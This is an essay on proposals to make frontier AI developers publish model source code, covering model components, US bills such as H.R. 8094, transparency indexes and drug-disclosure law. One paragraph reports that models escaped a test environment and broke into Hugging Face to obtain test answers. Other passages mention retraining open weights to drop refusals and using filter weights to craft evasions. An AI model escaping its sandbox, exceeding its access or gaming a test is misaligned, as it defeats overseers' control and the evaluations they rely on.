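# Should frontier AI developers have to publish the source code of deployed models? The case for and against, and the comparison with drug disclosure

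## The proposal and what AI developers publish today

Some people argue that if the public uses an AI model, the public should be able to read its code. They compare AI models with drugs. A drug's label lists its contents, and its maker has to test it in trials before selling it. An AI company can sell a model to hundreds of millions of people while keeping secret how it was made and choosing, for the most part, which test results to share. Supporters propose a publication requirement, a law that would make frontier developers publish the code of any deployed model, and possibly other parts of it. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

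The trouble starts with the word "code". In an AI model, the part that does most of the work is not code at all.

### How developers build and serve a model

With ordinary software, programmers write source code and a machine translates it into the finished product, so anyone who has the source essentially has the program. A large AI model is made differently. The developer gathers training data, which for a language model is an enormous body of text, and writes training code, the software and settings that turn the data into a model. The model starts as a vast set of random numbers. The training code runs a stretch of text through the model to predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this step an immense number of times. Later rounds use example answers and human ratings to make the model's behaviour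 more useful and acceptable.

The numbers left at the end of training are the model's weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington research institute's comparison of AI rules, defines them as the parameters that scale the signals passing between a network's neurons. According to aicentral's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, a model the size of Meta's Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of weights, in a file that can run to several hundred gigabytes. No programmer chose these numbers, and no one can read them the way one reads a program, but they hold most of what the model can do.

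To run the model, the developer needs inference code, the software that uses the weights to answer a request. The developer normally adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's message, and surrounds the model with filters and monitoring. "Source code", for an AI system, covers the training code, the inference code and this surrounding software, but not the weights. Most users never see this code. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces that the company's current models are available through ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the models. The user's words travel to the provider's servers, where the weights remain, and the servers send back an answer.

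A developer can publish any of these parts while keeping the others secret. *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), makes this point about software, data and weights. If a developer published only its source code, outsiders could not run the model without the weights, and they could not recreate the weights without the data and a great deal of computing power. If it published only the weights, outsiders could run the model but would have no account of how it was made. This is the case with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A fully open model, such as OLMo from the research institute AI2, comes with its training code and enough information about its data for others to rebuild it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), writing in the *Wisconsin Law Review*, conclude that openness is "neither all or nothing" and that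 the law should treat each component separately.

### Who has asked for publication, and in what words

The most direct attempt to require publication of source code by law concerned government agencies. In August 2017, New York City Council member James Vacca introduced a bill that would have required any city agency using algorithms to target services, impose penalties or police people to publish the source code. Agencies would also have had to run data sets submitted by the public through the system and return the results. NYU Privacy Research Group's *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill* reproduces the official summary. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) called the bill a necessary step and urged the council to pass it.

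The city administration responded that code is a small part of how agencies make decisions. Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, called the bill "unworkable", saying it could force the disclosure of confidential and proprietary information and so harm security or competition. Sunlight Foundation's *New York City commits to open data and open code* (2017) records both objections. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist and a critic more sympathetic to the bill, argued that code without data does not amount to transparency. Her statement is published as *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before the New York City Council*, dated 2018 although the hearing took place in October 2017.

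In December 2017 the council's technology committee replaced the bill's text. According to the legislative record, New York City Council's *Automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017), the new version set up a task force to recommend, among other things, how the public might "meaningfully assess" each system, with technical information made public "where appropriate". It also stated that nothing in the law required anyone to disclose proprietary information. The mayor returned the bill unsigned, and it became Local Law 49 of 2018. The NYCLU said in a press release that whether algorithms should be public at all was now one of the questions for the task force. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) did not report until November 2019. Its recommendations were advisory, and its members did not agree on every issue. Releasing code was not among its three headline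 themes, which were building capacity, broadening public discussion and formalising management.

Supporters of publication had a stronger case in New York than they have with commercial models, because a city agency spends public money and acts on people who cannot choose another provider. The source-code clause still lasted less than four months. Industry objected on grounds of trade secrets and security, and an AI company would raise the same objections today.

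After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the demand turned to companies and began to draw on the comparison with medicine. *Why we can't open-source a solution to A.I.'s ethical issues* (Hvilshøj, 2023), a commentary published in *Fortune* that June, proposed that governments test AI systems before release, much as they scrutinise medical products. Hvilshøj, who led machine learning at the company Encord, also wanted anyone releasing a model to give "clear details" about it, including the training data and the code used to develop it. The essay supports approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests and may refuse a product based on the results, along with a duty to describe the model. It does not call for developers to publish the source code itself.

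Jim Samuel, who leads the public informatics programmes at Rutgers University, goes much further. Samuel, in *The critical need for transparency and regulation*, objects that users of ChatGPT and similar products can see only what goes in and what comes out. He has several arguments:

- The makers of closed models built them on open research, the transformer design included, and it is wrong to turn that inheritance into a private black box.
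- People who must use these systems, or compete against them, have a right to know what data went into them. He calls the data "ingredients", which is about as close as he comes to a medicine's label.
- A few owners of opaque and very general systems would gain extraordinary power over everyone else.

He dismisses fear of abuse and worries about global security as "feeble excuses" for secrecy without examining either, which is the weakest part of his case. He wants the underlying model and its training data to be open, but concedes that a sustainable business may need "some level of opacity of final production systems". A law requiring developers to publish the source code of deployed products would therefore leave out some of what he wants opened, and might cover some of what he is willing to leave closed.

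Other advocates of disclosure ask for information other than code. In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, O'Reilly (2023) proposed a system modelled on company accounts. Developers would regularly report the measurements they already use to manage their models and prevent misuse, in a standard format, and auditors would check the reports. The America First Policy Institute wants developers to publish their specifications for how a system should behave, their evaluation results, their child safety policies and their critical security incidents. James Landay of Stanford HAI does want the code, along with the training data or a thorough, auditable account of it. But he looks to universities to build such models, and the Stanford HAI article setting out his view does not call for compelling companies.

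Events in 2026 strengthened the general complaint. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models, one of them already publicly released, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking. An essay in Fortune (2026) argued that the public learned of this and similar failures only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have found out. That is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity, but the larger point holds. However, the public lacked an incident report in this case, and publishing OpenAI's training code would not have provided one.

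### What developers publish at the end of 2026

The main public document about a closed frontier model is its system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards that the developer issues around the time of release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, covers attempts to talk the model out of its restrictions, false statements, deception of users, behaviour in realistic work settings, and how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. It also has sections on outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. According to its table of contents, the section on data and training takes up about one page of more than seventy. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, are similar, with one section on data and training and many on biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities and the related safeguards.

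The leading developers already publish a fair amount of test evidence, meaning the plans, results and incident reports that show how a product behaves. They also publish some of their instructions to the model. OpenAI has a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, both long documents on how their models should act, and Anthropic posts the system prompts of its Claude apps. The developers keep the training code, the training data and, for the strongest models, the weights private.

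Developers differ most on whether they publish weights. *The state of open source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) reproduces a ranking of 1 September 2026 in which the top four models were closed and the next four were open-weight. A letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, as part of a campaign by more than twenty companies against early restrictions on open-weight models, says anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run" them. "Inspect" overstates the access because, as Landay points out, a downloader still cannot see how the developer built the model or what it trained on. He calls the arrangement "open distribution". Mozilla's figures support his point, since none of sixteen notable open releases came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. Full release is possible, though, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained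 a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code together.

The widest measure of what AI developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and several other universities have compiled since 2023. It scores companies out of 100, on 100 indicators that run from data sources to usage statistics. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored thirteen companies and found an average of about 41, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, xAI and Midjourney share nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or their steps to reduce those risks. Anthropic, Google, Amazon,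 OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36.

The fall in scores since 2024 only partly reflects new secrecy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators for 2025 and made several harder to meet, so the two years' scores do not measure quite the same thing. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, a high scorer, had disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but no longer did in 2025. The 2025 scores cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, according to the list in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). All three companies have since replaced those models.

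Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee openness about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of the models assessed in the index, yet they averaged 30, well below the mean for all thirteen companies. Only one of the index's hundred indicators covers release of the code needed to train and run a model. A developer that published its source code would gain that point and perhaps a few more for what the code revealed about the model's design and training stages. It could still withhold its data sources, usage figures and record of incidents. Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effect. Even on testing, where companies disclose most, they often gave too little detail for an outsider to repeat the work.

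### The state of the law

No jurisdiction appears to compel a developer to publish the code of a frontier model. The best evidence is a CSIS comparison of nine frameworks: six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine would have developers publish a safety framework, often in redacted form, and assess and reduce risks. Publishing code is not among the common duties of any of them, and eight include security measures, such as keeping unauthorised people away from the weights. The comparison stops at June 2026 and leaves out most of the world, so it could have missed a law elsewhere. Newer proposals concern disclosure more generally. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports on one of them, a US Senate measure that the Federal Trade Commission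 would enforce. The EU's AI Act comes nearest to rewarding publication because, as the European Open Source AI Index notes, it subjects open-source models to lighter scrutiny.

A drafter therefore has no statute to copy and must first decide which parts of a system become public and which companies the rule binds. If drug law is the precedent, the drafter needs to know what it actually makes public and whether models are enough like drugs for the precedent to apply. The drafter can then estimate what outsiders would learn from the code and weigh that against the harm to safety, competition and investment. A rule that still looks worthwhile must overcome trade secret protection and other obstacles, and must work better than narrower rules. Under any version of the rule, someone must also be able to check that the code a company publishes is the code it runs.

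## Deciding what must be published, and by whom

If a law required companies to publish "the source code of every deployed model", a company's lawyers could argue that its training code is exempt because the company ran it months before release and never deployed it. They could add that the system prompt is English text rather than code, and that the safety filters are separate products. That would leave only the inference code, which reveals less about a model's behaviour than almost any other part. To require more, drafters would have to name the parts they want published, and they would need to know what each one would reveal.

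### The parts of a chatbot

A law could name at least seven parts of a deployed chatbot: the training code, inference code, weights, training data, system prompt, tool-using software and safety filters. The tool-using software lets the model search the web, open files or run commands, and passes the results back to it. The safety filters screen users' requests and the model's answers.

| Part | What a reader learns | What a copier gains | Can the developer undo publication? |
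|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | The stages of training and, in part, what behaviour the developer rewarded | Methods that may have taken years of experiments to find | No, though the methods lose value as better ones appear |
| Inference code | How the servers run the model quickly and cheaply | Lower running costs | No, though newer versions supersede it |
| Weights | Little by reading them, a great deal by running and testing them | The finished model, and the means to retrain it without its safeguards | No; every copy goes on working |
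| Training data | What the model learned from, including any copyrighted or private material and any leaked test questions | A cleaned and sorted collection, ready to use | No |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions | Very little | Mostly; the developer can replace it the same day |
| Tool-using software | What the model can reach, and when it must ask a person's permission | A working agent to attach to another model | Partly; the developer can fix weaknesses, but copies remain |
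| Safety filters | What the developer blocks, and how strictly | A ready-made filter or, for an attacker, a guide to evading one | Partly; the developer can build a new filter, at a cost |

Weights are the hardest case. Outsiders who have them can test the model without the company's permission and examine what happens inside it as it answers. But competitors who have them can avoid the cost of training, and anyone can retrain the model to drop its refusals. Published weights also cannot be recalled. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly online. Congress could repeal a publication requirement that turned out badly, but the copies already made would remain.

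Publishing the system prompt is much easier to justify. xAI began posting the prompts of its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after blaming an unauthorised change to the prompt for a run of strange answers about South Africa. When Grok produced antisemitic posts that July, the published prompts included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which xAI then removed. The prompt was only part of the explanation, since another model might have followed the same instruction harmlessly. But publishing it let outsiders identify that part while revealing almost nothing useful to competitors. A law on prompts should require companies to publish every version with its dates, because they can change a prompt overnight. Someone would still have to check that the posted prompt is the one in use.

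The case for secrecy is strongest for safety filters. Many filters are small models with their own code and weights. The code might show only which categories the developer screens for and what happens after a match. But with the weights, an attacker could test millions of phrasings on a private machine, with no account for the company to suspend, and send only the ones that got through to the real service. A law that required developers to publish "everything needed to run the product" would include those weights.

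### How a company could comply and reveal almost nothing

A rule limited to code has a basic weakness because a model's decisions also depend on numbers that the code need not contain. For example, a lending program might multiply an applicant's income by *a*, subtract the applicant's debt multiplied by *b*, and approve the loan if the result is above zero. Suppose an applicant earns $50,000 and owes $40,000. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the result is 10,000 and the program approves the loan. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, the result is −30,000 and the program refuses it. The code is identical in both cases. A company could comply with the rule by publishing the code and withholding *a* and *b*, but outsiders would be unable to predict the program's decisions from the code.

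Language models have the same structure on a far larger scale. In 2023 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released llama2.c, a program that runs a language model in about 700 lines of C. The same code can write simple children's stories using a small set of weights trained on such stories, or run the seven-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, a general-purpose model. Studying the program would show how such models calculate, but not what either one is likely to tell a user. A frontier developer's inference code is longer and more valuable, but mostly because it spreads the work across many chips and saves money.

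Training code is more informative. If a developer had rewarded its model for keeping users talking, the code might show it, which is the best reason to include it in a publication requirement. But developers often take the reward from a separate model trained to imitate human ratings. The published code would then show only that the developer rewarded high scores. The reward model's weights and the raters' instructions would determine what earned a high score, and neither is source code. Settings files also contain much of what matters, such as how much of each kind of data the developer used, so a drafter should mention them explicitly.

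Companies already publish some code voluntarily. OpenAI released the source code of its Codex command-line tool in 2025, and Google did the same with a similar tool for Gemini. Programmers can read how these tools open files and ask for permission, but the models behind them stayed on the companies' servers. If a law required only "source code", a company could add its inference code to a release like these and claim to have complied, and the public would learn little more about how the model behaves.

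### What counts as open-source AI

A drafter could avoid listing parts by requiring that models be "open source", but that only moves the problem into another definition. The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and that the developer supply three things for the purpose:

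- the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that prepared the data;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

The rule on data is a compromise. Developers must describe all of the data, including what they cannot share, and explain how they obtained, selected and processed it, but they need not release it. They must also list the data that is publicly available or on sale, and say where to get it. The Initiative chose this rule because some data, such as medical records, cannot lawfully be shared, and a stricter rule would exclude models built on it. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, objected that the compromise erodes the meaning of "open source", since nobody can fully study a system without its data. The Initiative's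 position is more practical for a compulsory rule, because a law that required the data itself would often force companies to publish other people's copyrighted work or private information.

Few well-known models meet even the compromise definition. When the Initiative tested a draft, AI2's OLMo and Google's older T5 passed, while Llama 2 and xAI's first Grok did not.

The EU's AI Act uses a looser test. It excuses a model from some documentation duties if the developer releases it under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not require the developer to publish the training code or data, though a separate rule requires a summary of the training data for open and closed models alike. A model can therefore qualify for the exemption without meeting the Initiative's definition. The exemption does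 not cover models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

In *Untangling AI Openness*, published in the *Wisconsin Law Review*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue for treating each component of an AI system separately, an approach they call "differential openness". They divide a system into components that range from computing power to human labour, and give each its own scale from closed to open. More openness in one component can serve one policy goal and damage another. Published weights, for example, help both independent researchers and foreign competitors. On this view, a legislature has to decide what it wants to achieve before it chooses which components to open. The seven rows of the table above support this. Instead of source code, a legislature would need the system prompt to find out what a company tells its chatbot to do, and the weights or some controlled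 access to them for independent testing.

### What H.R. 8094 would make companies disclose

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), a bill in the US House of Representatives, addresses both what must be disclosed and who must disclose it. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced it on 26 March 2026. It concerns foundation models, meaning general-purpose models trained on broad data, generally with at least a billion weights. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, would have a year from enactment to write the detailed rules, which would apply 90 days later.

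The bill's official title promises public information about "the training data and algorithms" of these models. Its list of disclosures contains no algorithms. It also leaves out source code, weights and system prompts. Companies would have to provide:

1. a "sufficiently detailed" summary of where the training data came from and how they collected it, and whether and how they collect and keep data while people use the model;
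2. a broad description of the data's size and composition, including languages and demographic information;
3. a description of their procedures for governing data;
4. the model's intended purposes, foreseen limitations and risks, past edits, version, release date and knowledge cutoff, and how the company monitors and responds to incidents;
5. the languages the model supports;
6. their efforts to follow the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a similar federally approved standard, or a specification of how the model should behave;
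7. the model's results on public or industry-standard tests, including its precautions in twelve areas that run from medical questions and biological weapons to elections, hiring and the treatment of minors;
8. the computing power used to train and operate the model.

Beyer, who consulted the industry on the bill, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* that the public "can have some insight" into how companies train and test their models. The list fits that modest aim. The sponsors justify the bill in *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) by stating that information about training data, training and testing is generally unavailable to the public. That is more accurate for training data than for testing, since the leading developers' system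 cards already cover tests and risks. The bill would add most on training data and computing power, two of the subjects on which the Foundation Model Transparency Index found companies most secretive. How much it added would depend on how the FTC defined "sufficiently detailed".

Companies would publish the information on their own websites in a form consumers can understand, and the FTC would host a central site with a machine-readable version. A company could comply through a system card if the card contained what the FTC required. Companies could give the FTC sensitive information, including anything that would compromise a model's cybersecurity, without publishing it.

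A company could also redact what it publishes or submits where necessary to protect its own security, the model's security, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. It would have to briefly identify and justify each redaction. Trade secrecy is not a permitted ground, so a company that wanted to hide the composition of its data for commercial reasons would have to present this as a security matter. The clause is too wide because it covers what companies submit to the FTC as well as what they publish. A company could therefore black out the confidential copy too, and the bill sets up no special procedure for challenging a redaction. A drafter who borrows the clause should limit it to the public version.

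Some legislators want developers to give their code to the government. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, the bill would require developers of the largest systems to hand over code, training data, weights and details of the architecture when a federal testing programme requested them. A company that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. H.R. 8094 would give the public descriptions, whereas a requirement to publish source code would give the public some of the more sensitive material that S. 2938 would give to officials.

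### Who would have to comply

H.R. 8094 binds anyone who "provides use of or services from" a foundation model that meets at least one of four tests:

- **Capability.** The model performs at a high level, or "could be easily modified" to do so, on tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, the national economy, consumer protection, civil rights, or public health or safety.
- **Users.** It has more than 10 million monthly users in total, including the users of other organisations that rely on it.
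- **Downloads.** It has more than 10 million monthly downloads, if people typically download it once and then use it.
- **Computing power.** Its training took more than 10^26 operations, the individual sums a computer performs. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust a model after its main training run, count towards the total.

The bill applies these tests to the model but places the duties on whoever provides it. Read literally, it covers a start-up with 500 customers if its app runs on a model that 300 million people use elsewhere. The sponsors seem to have expected this, because the bill requires less for products built on another covered model. Providers of those products would link to the original developer's disclosures and report only the significant changes they made themselves. Small and new businesses would get guidance and three months free of penalties. The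 FTC would also have to give any company at least 14 days' notice that it is covered before taking enforcement action.

The FTC could update the numerical thresholds by regulation, but the text mistakenly empowers it to change the number of "monthly output instances" in the capability test, which has no such number. The phrase may be left over from an older version, since Beyer's draft of the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* is labeled with the number of a bill from the previous Congress. The mistake matters because the capability test is the vaguest of the four and gives the FTC no number to adjust.

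### An exemption without a definition

A "fully open-source model" is exempt from all the FTC's rules under H.R. 8094. Neither the draft nor the text that the House received defines the term, although the latter defines "minor", "senior" and "new business". The bill's effect would depend considerably on the definition.

If the FTC adopted something like the EU's test, a company could qualify for an exemption by releasing weights under a suitable licence with some information on architecture and use. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released weights but scored poorly on the transparency index, so the exemption would excuse some of the companies with the most left to disclose.

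The Open Source Initiative's stricter definition would narrow the exemption to models such as OLMo, whose developers already publish a good deal about their data. But it does not require test results, known risks or plans for handling incidents, so a developer could meet it in full without telling the public anything about whether the model helps people build weapons. That omission is more serious for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights if a danger is discovered later. The simplest fix would be to excuse open models only from the disclosures that their release makes redundant, and to keep the duties on risks, tests and incidents for everyone.

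### The Senate bill

Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two Democrats and two Republicans, announced their own disclosure bill on 24 September 2026. Gold reported that it would also rely on the FTC to enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

The two bills differ most clearly in their origins. The House sponsors began with how companies build and test models, while the four senators had earlier pressed companies about harm to users, especially children. Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies* (2025) describes letters the senators sent to eight companies that December, which cited reports that chatbots had encouraged self-harm and suicidal thoughts in children. The recipients included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but also Character.AI and Luka, which make companion chatbots and are not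 frontier developers. In a passage released by Senator Katie Britt's office, the senators argued that disclosure lets outside evaluators assess a model's risks and helps consumers make better-informed decisions. H.R. 8094 mentions minors only within one of the twelve areas for test results. Both bills have the same enforcer but may differ in coverage, so a drafter choosing between them should compare their thresholds, redactions and treatment of open models line by line.

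Neither bill is certain to become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Three models under the House bill's tests

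Three hypothetical models show how the four tests in H.R. 8094 would work. The first is a general assistant that a frontier developer runs on its own servers. The second is an open-weight coding model that becomes good at breaking into computer systems once someone retrains it to ignore its safeguards. The third is a companion chatbot that is popular with teenagers and runs on a small model its maker trained.

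Only the computing test needs a calculation. A common estimate of the operations in a standard language model's main training run is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words in the training text). If the assistant has 300 billion weights and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, the main run took 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 7.2 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning adds 2 × 10^25, for a total of 9.2 × 10^25. The companion model has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

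| Test | General assistant | Open-weight coding model | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky capability | Probably meets it | Meets it after easy retraining | Arguable |
| Over 10 million monthly users | Yes: 300 million | No: 4 million across all hosts | No: 8 million |
| Over 10 million monthly downloads | No: weights stay private | No: 900,000 | No: weights stay private |
| Over 10^26 operations | No: 9.2 × 10^25 | No: 4 × 10^25 | No: 7.2 × 10^23 |
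| Result | Covered | Covered, but perhaps exempt | Probably escapes |

The assistant is covered because of how many users it has. Its training computation is below the threshold, although one more round of training at 10^25 operations would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^26 and put it above. The user test works poorly for new models, because the bill aims at transparency "before commercial deployment", when they have no users to count. A new assistant below the computing threshold would be covered on its first day only if the FTC could show that it met the capability test.

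The coding model's treatment depends entirely on terms that the bill leaves undefined. Someone has to decide whether the model's hacking ability is "high", whether retraining it is "easy", and whether publishing its weights makes it "fully open-source". Two honest regulators could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. The developer might not know how many users the model has, because other companies host it and don't have to report their numbers.

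The companion chatbot is the kind of product that worried the four senators, but it falls below every numerical threshold in the House bill. The FTC could argue that holding a teenager's attention is a task that poses a significant risk to consumer protection, but the company could reasonably reply that the test was written for dangerous technical skills. If the company rented the general assistant's model instead of training its own, the bill would cover it, even though the app and its teenage users would be the same. A legislature concerned about such products needs a test based on use or audience, such as a lower user threshold for services that many minors use.

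These tests were designed for a bill that requires descriptions and test results, and not all of them would suit a publication requirement. A model's danger is a good reason to demand more test evidence about it, but using the same capability test for weights would require developers to release the most dangerous models to everyone. The user test better fits the supporters' argument, which rests on the public's use of a model, but a popular model can also be dangerous. A drafter could safely use any of the four tests to require system prompts or test evidence, but a requirement to publish weights would need a capability limit that exempts the most dangerous models.

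## What drug law makes public, what it keeps secret, and what this has achieved

US drug law makes public what a drug is, what it is for and how it performed in tests. It does not make companies publish how they manufacture the drug, and it protects much of that know-how. The main exception is the patent, in which a company tells rivals how to make its invention in return for a period of monopoly.

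A hypothetical example shows when each disclosure comes. A company applies for a patent on a new blood-pressure pill in January 2010 and starts human trials in January 2014. In January 2021, it asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the US, for permission to sell the pill, and it gets permission in January 2022.

### Before approval

The patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so the public can read about the pill's chemistry from July 2011. Patent law requires the company to describe the invention well enough for a skilled chemist to make and use it without undue experimentation. The description is usually far from a complete recipe, because the company files years before it works out how to mass-produce the pill, and it need not add what it learns later. The inventor must also disclose the best method they know at the time of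 filing, but since 2011 courts have been unable to strike down a patent for omitting it.

Before testing the pill in people, the company files an investigational new drug application with the FDA. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014) bars the agency from revealing that the application exists unless its existence is already public. FindLaw's January 2025 text has the same wording.

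The public can see more of the trials than of the application. After the first small safety studies, a company must register most drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database run by the National Library of Medicine, within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The entry describes the trial's design, planned size and primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the drug worked. If the company later reports a more flattering measurement instead, the public record shows the switch.

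Results are due on the same site a year after the company finishes collecting data on the primary outcome. They are summary tables showing how many people completed the trial, how each group did and what harm they suffered. For trials that reached that point since January 2017, the company must also post the protocol (the detailed plan of the trial) and the statistical analysis plan. A company seeking a drug's first approval can delay the results. If the last trial of the blood-pressure pill finished in January 2020, its results would ordinarily be due in January 2021, but the company could hold them until 30 days after approval, in February 2022.

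The application for approval contains far more than the public tables, and almost all of it stays secret during the review. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group CSPI, quotes the regulation, under which no data in an application is available to the public before the approval letter, even if the application's existence is publicly known. But the FDA's commissioner may release a summary of selected evidence when the public needs it to discuss a pending question, for example at an open meeting of the agency's outside advisers.

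### After approval

Much of a drug's regulatory file becomes public once the drug is approved. The most familiar disclosure is the label, a long document for doctors and pharmacists that lists the active ingredient and its quantity, the approved uses, doses, warnings, side effects and main trial results.

The FDA's *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an application*, section 314.430 of the agency's regulations, governs the rest. Its 2001 edition, most of which still applies, makes the following available immediately after approval:

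- summaries of the evidence on safety and effectiveness;
- the protocols of tests and studies, unless the company shows that they contain trade secrets or confidential commercial information;
- reports of adverse reactions and complaints, without the names of patients or doctors;
- the active ingredients, and any inactive ingredients already made public;
- methods for analysing the drug, unless they are secret and serve no regulatory purpose;
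- correspondence between the company and the FDA about the application, with confidential parts removed.

The company has to write the summary in its application in roughly as much detail as a medical journal article, and the Code of Federal Regulations allows the FDA to use that text for the public version. Since 2007, Congress has also required the FDA to post its own review documents within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. These are more useful than the company's account because the FDA's doctors and statisticians check the company's analysis and often redo parts of it. The documents must also record disagreements among the reviewers and how the agency resolved them.

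The full trial reports become public later, if at all. Under section 314.430, outsiders can request unpublished safety and effectiveness data once the FDA approves the first generic copy, or once it legally could. By then the data has lost most of its value to competitors. Outsiders can also request the data if the company abandons its application, or if the FDA rejects it and the company has exhausted its appeals. In every case, the company can try to show "extraordinary circumstances" that justify secrecy.

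Disclosure continues for as long as the drug is on sale. The company must send the FDA any report of a serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days, and patients and doctors can report directly. The agency publishes the reports, without identifying details, in a searchable database. The reports are useful for spotting problems but are a poor measure of how often a drug causes harm, because a report does not prove that the drug was the cause, many harms go unreported, and the database does not record how many people took the drug without harm.

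### Rejection letters

When the FDA decides it cannot approve an application in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter that lists the deficiencies and often suggests how to fix them. Until 2025 the agency published these letters only for drugs it later approved. Jungman (2025) explains in *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics* that a company whose application was not public could receive a letter, correct the problems and reapply without outsiders knowing.

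When companies were left to describe the letters, they omitted most of the contents. FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases in a 2015 analysis. The letters gave 687 reasons for withholding approval, and the press releases reflected 93 of them, about 14%, according to *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by Josh Morrison of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner. In seven letters, the FDA noted more deaths among patients who took the drug, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned this. The need to keep a press release short hardly excuses leaving out deaths.

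The FDA began changing its policy in July 2025 by putting more than 200 letters in one database. *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that all of them concerned products that later won approval, and that the agency had already published most of them elsewhere. That September the FDA went further, promising to release new letters promptly after sending them and posting 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. In *Complete Response Letters*, its introduction to the database, the agency argues that the letters help other developers avoid the same mistakes and give patients and investors a fuller account. It removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publishing them.

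The policy conflicts with the agency's own regulation, which forbids it to reveal an undisclosed application before approval. In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned against the releases on behalf of an unnamed drug maker. According to FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update*, the firm found that at least 36 of the 127 published letters on unapproved applications concerned applications that had never been public. The firm also objected that the FDA had changed its position without acknowledging or adequately explaining the change.

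The agency paused the releases that month and confirmed the pause in July. Days later it posted 14 more letters, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the agency also planned to propose a rule in October 2026 to "clarify and expand the discretion" of its commissioner over the letters. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the releases seemed to have stopped again. But the agency has since posted two prominent letters from November, one to Summit Therapeutics about a lung cancer drug and one to Capricor Therapeutics about a muscular dystrophy treatment. On 2 December, Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, advised companies to write their press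 releases on the assumption that investors will soon see the letter.

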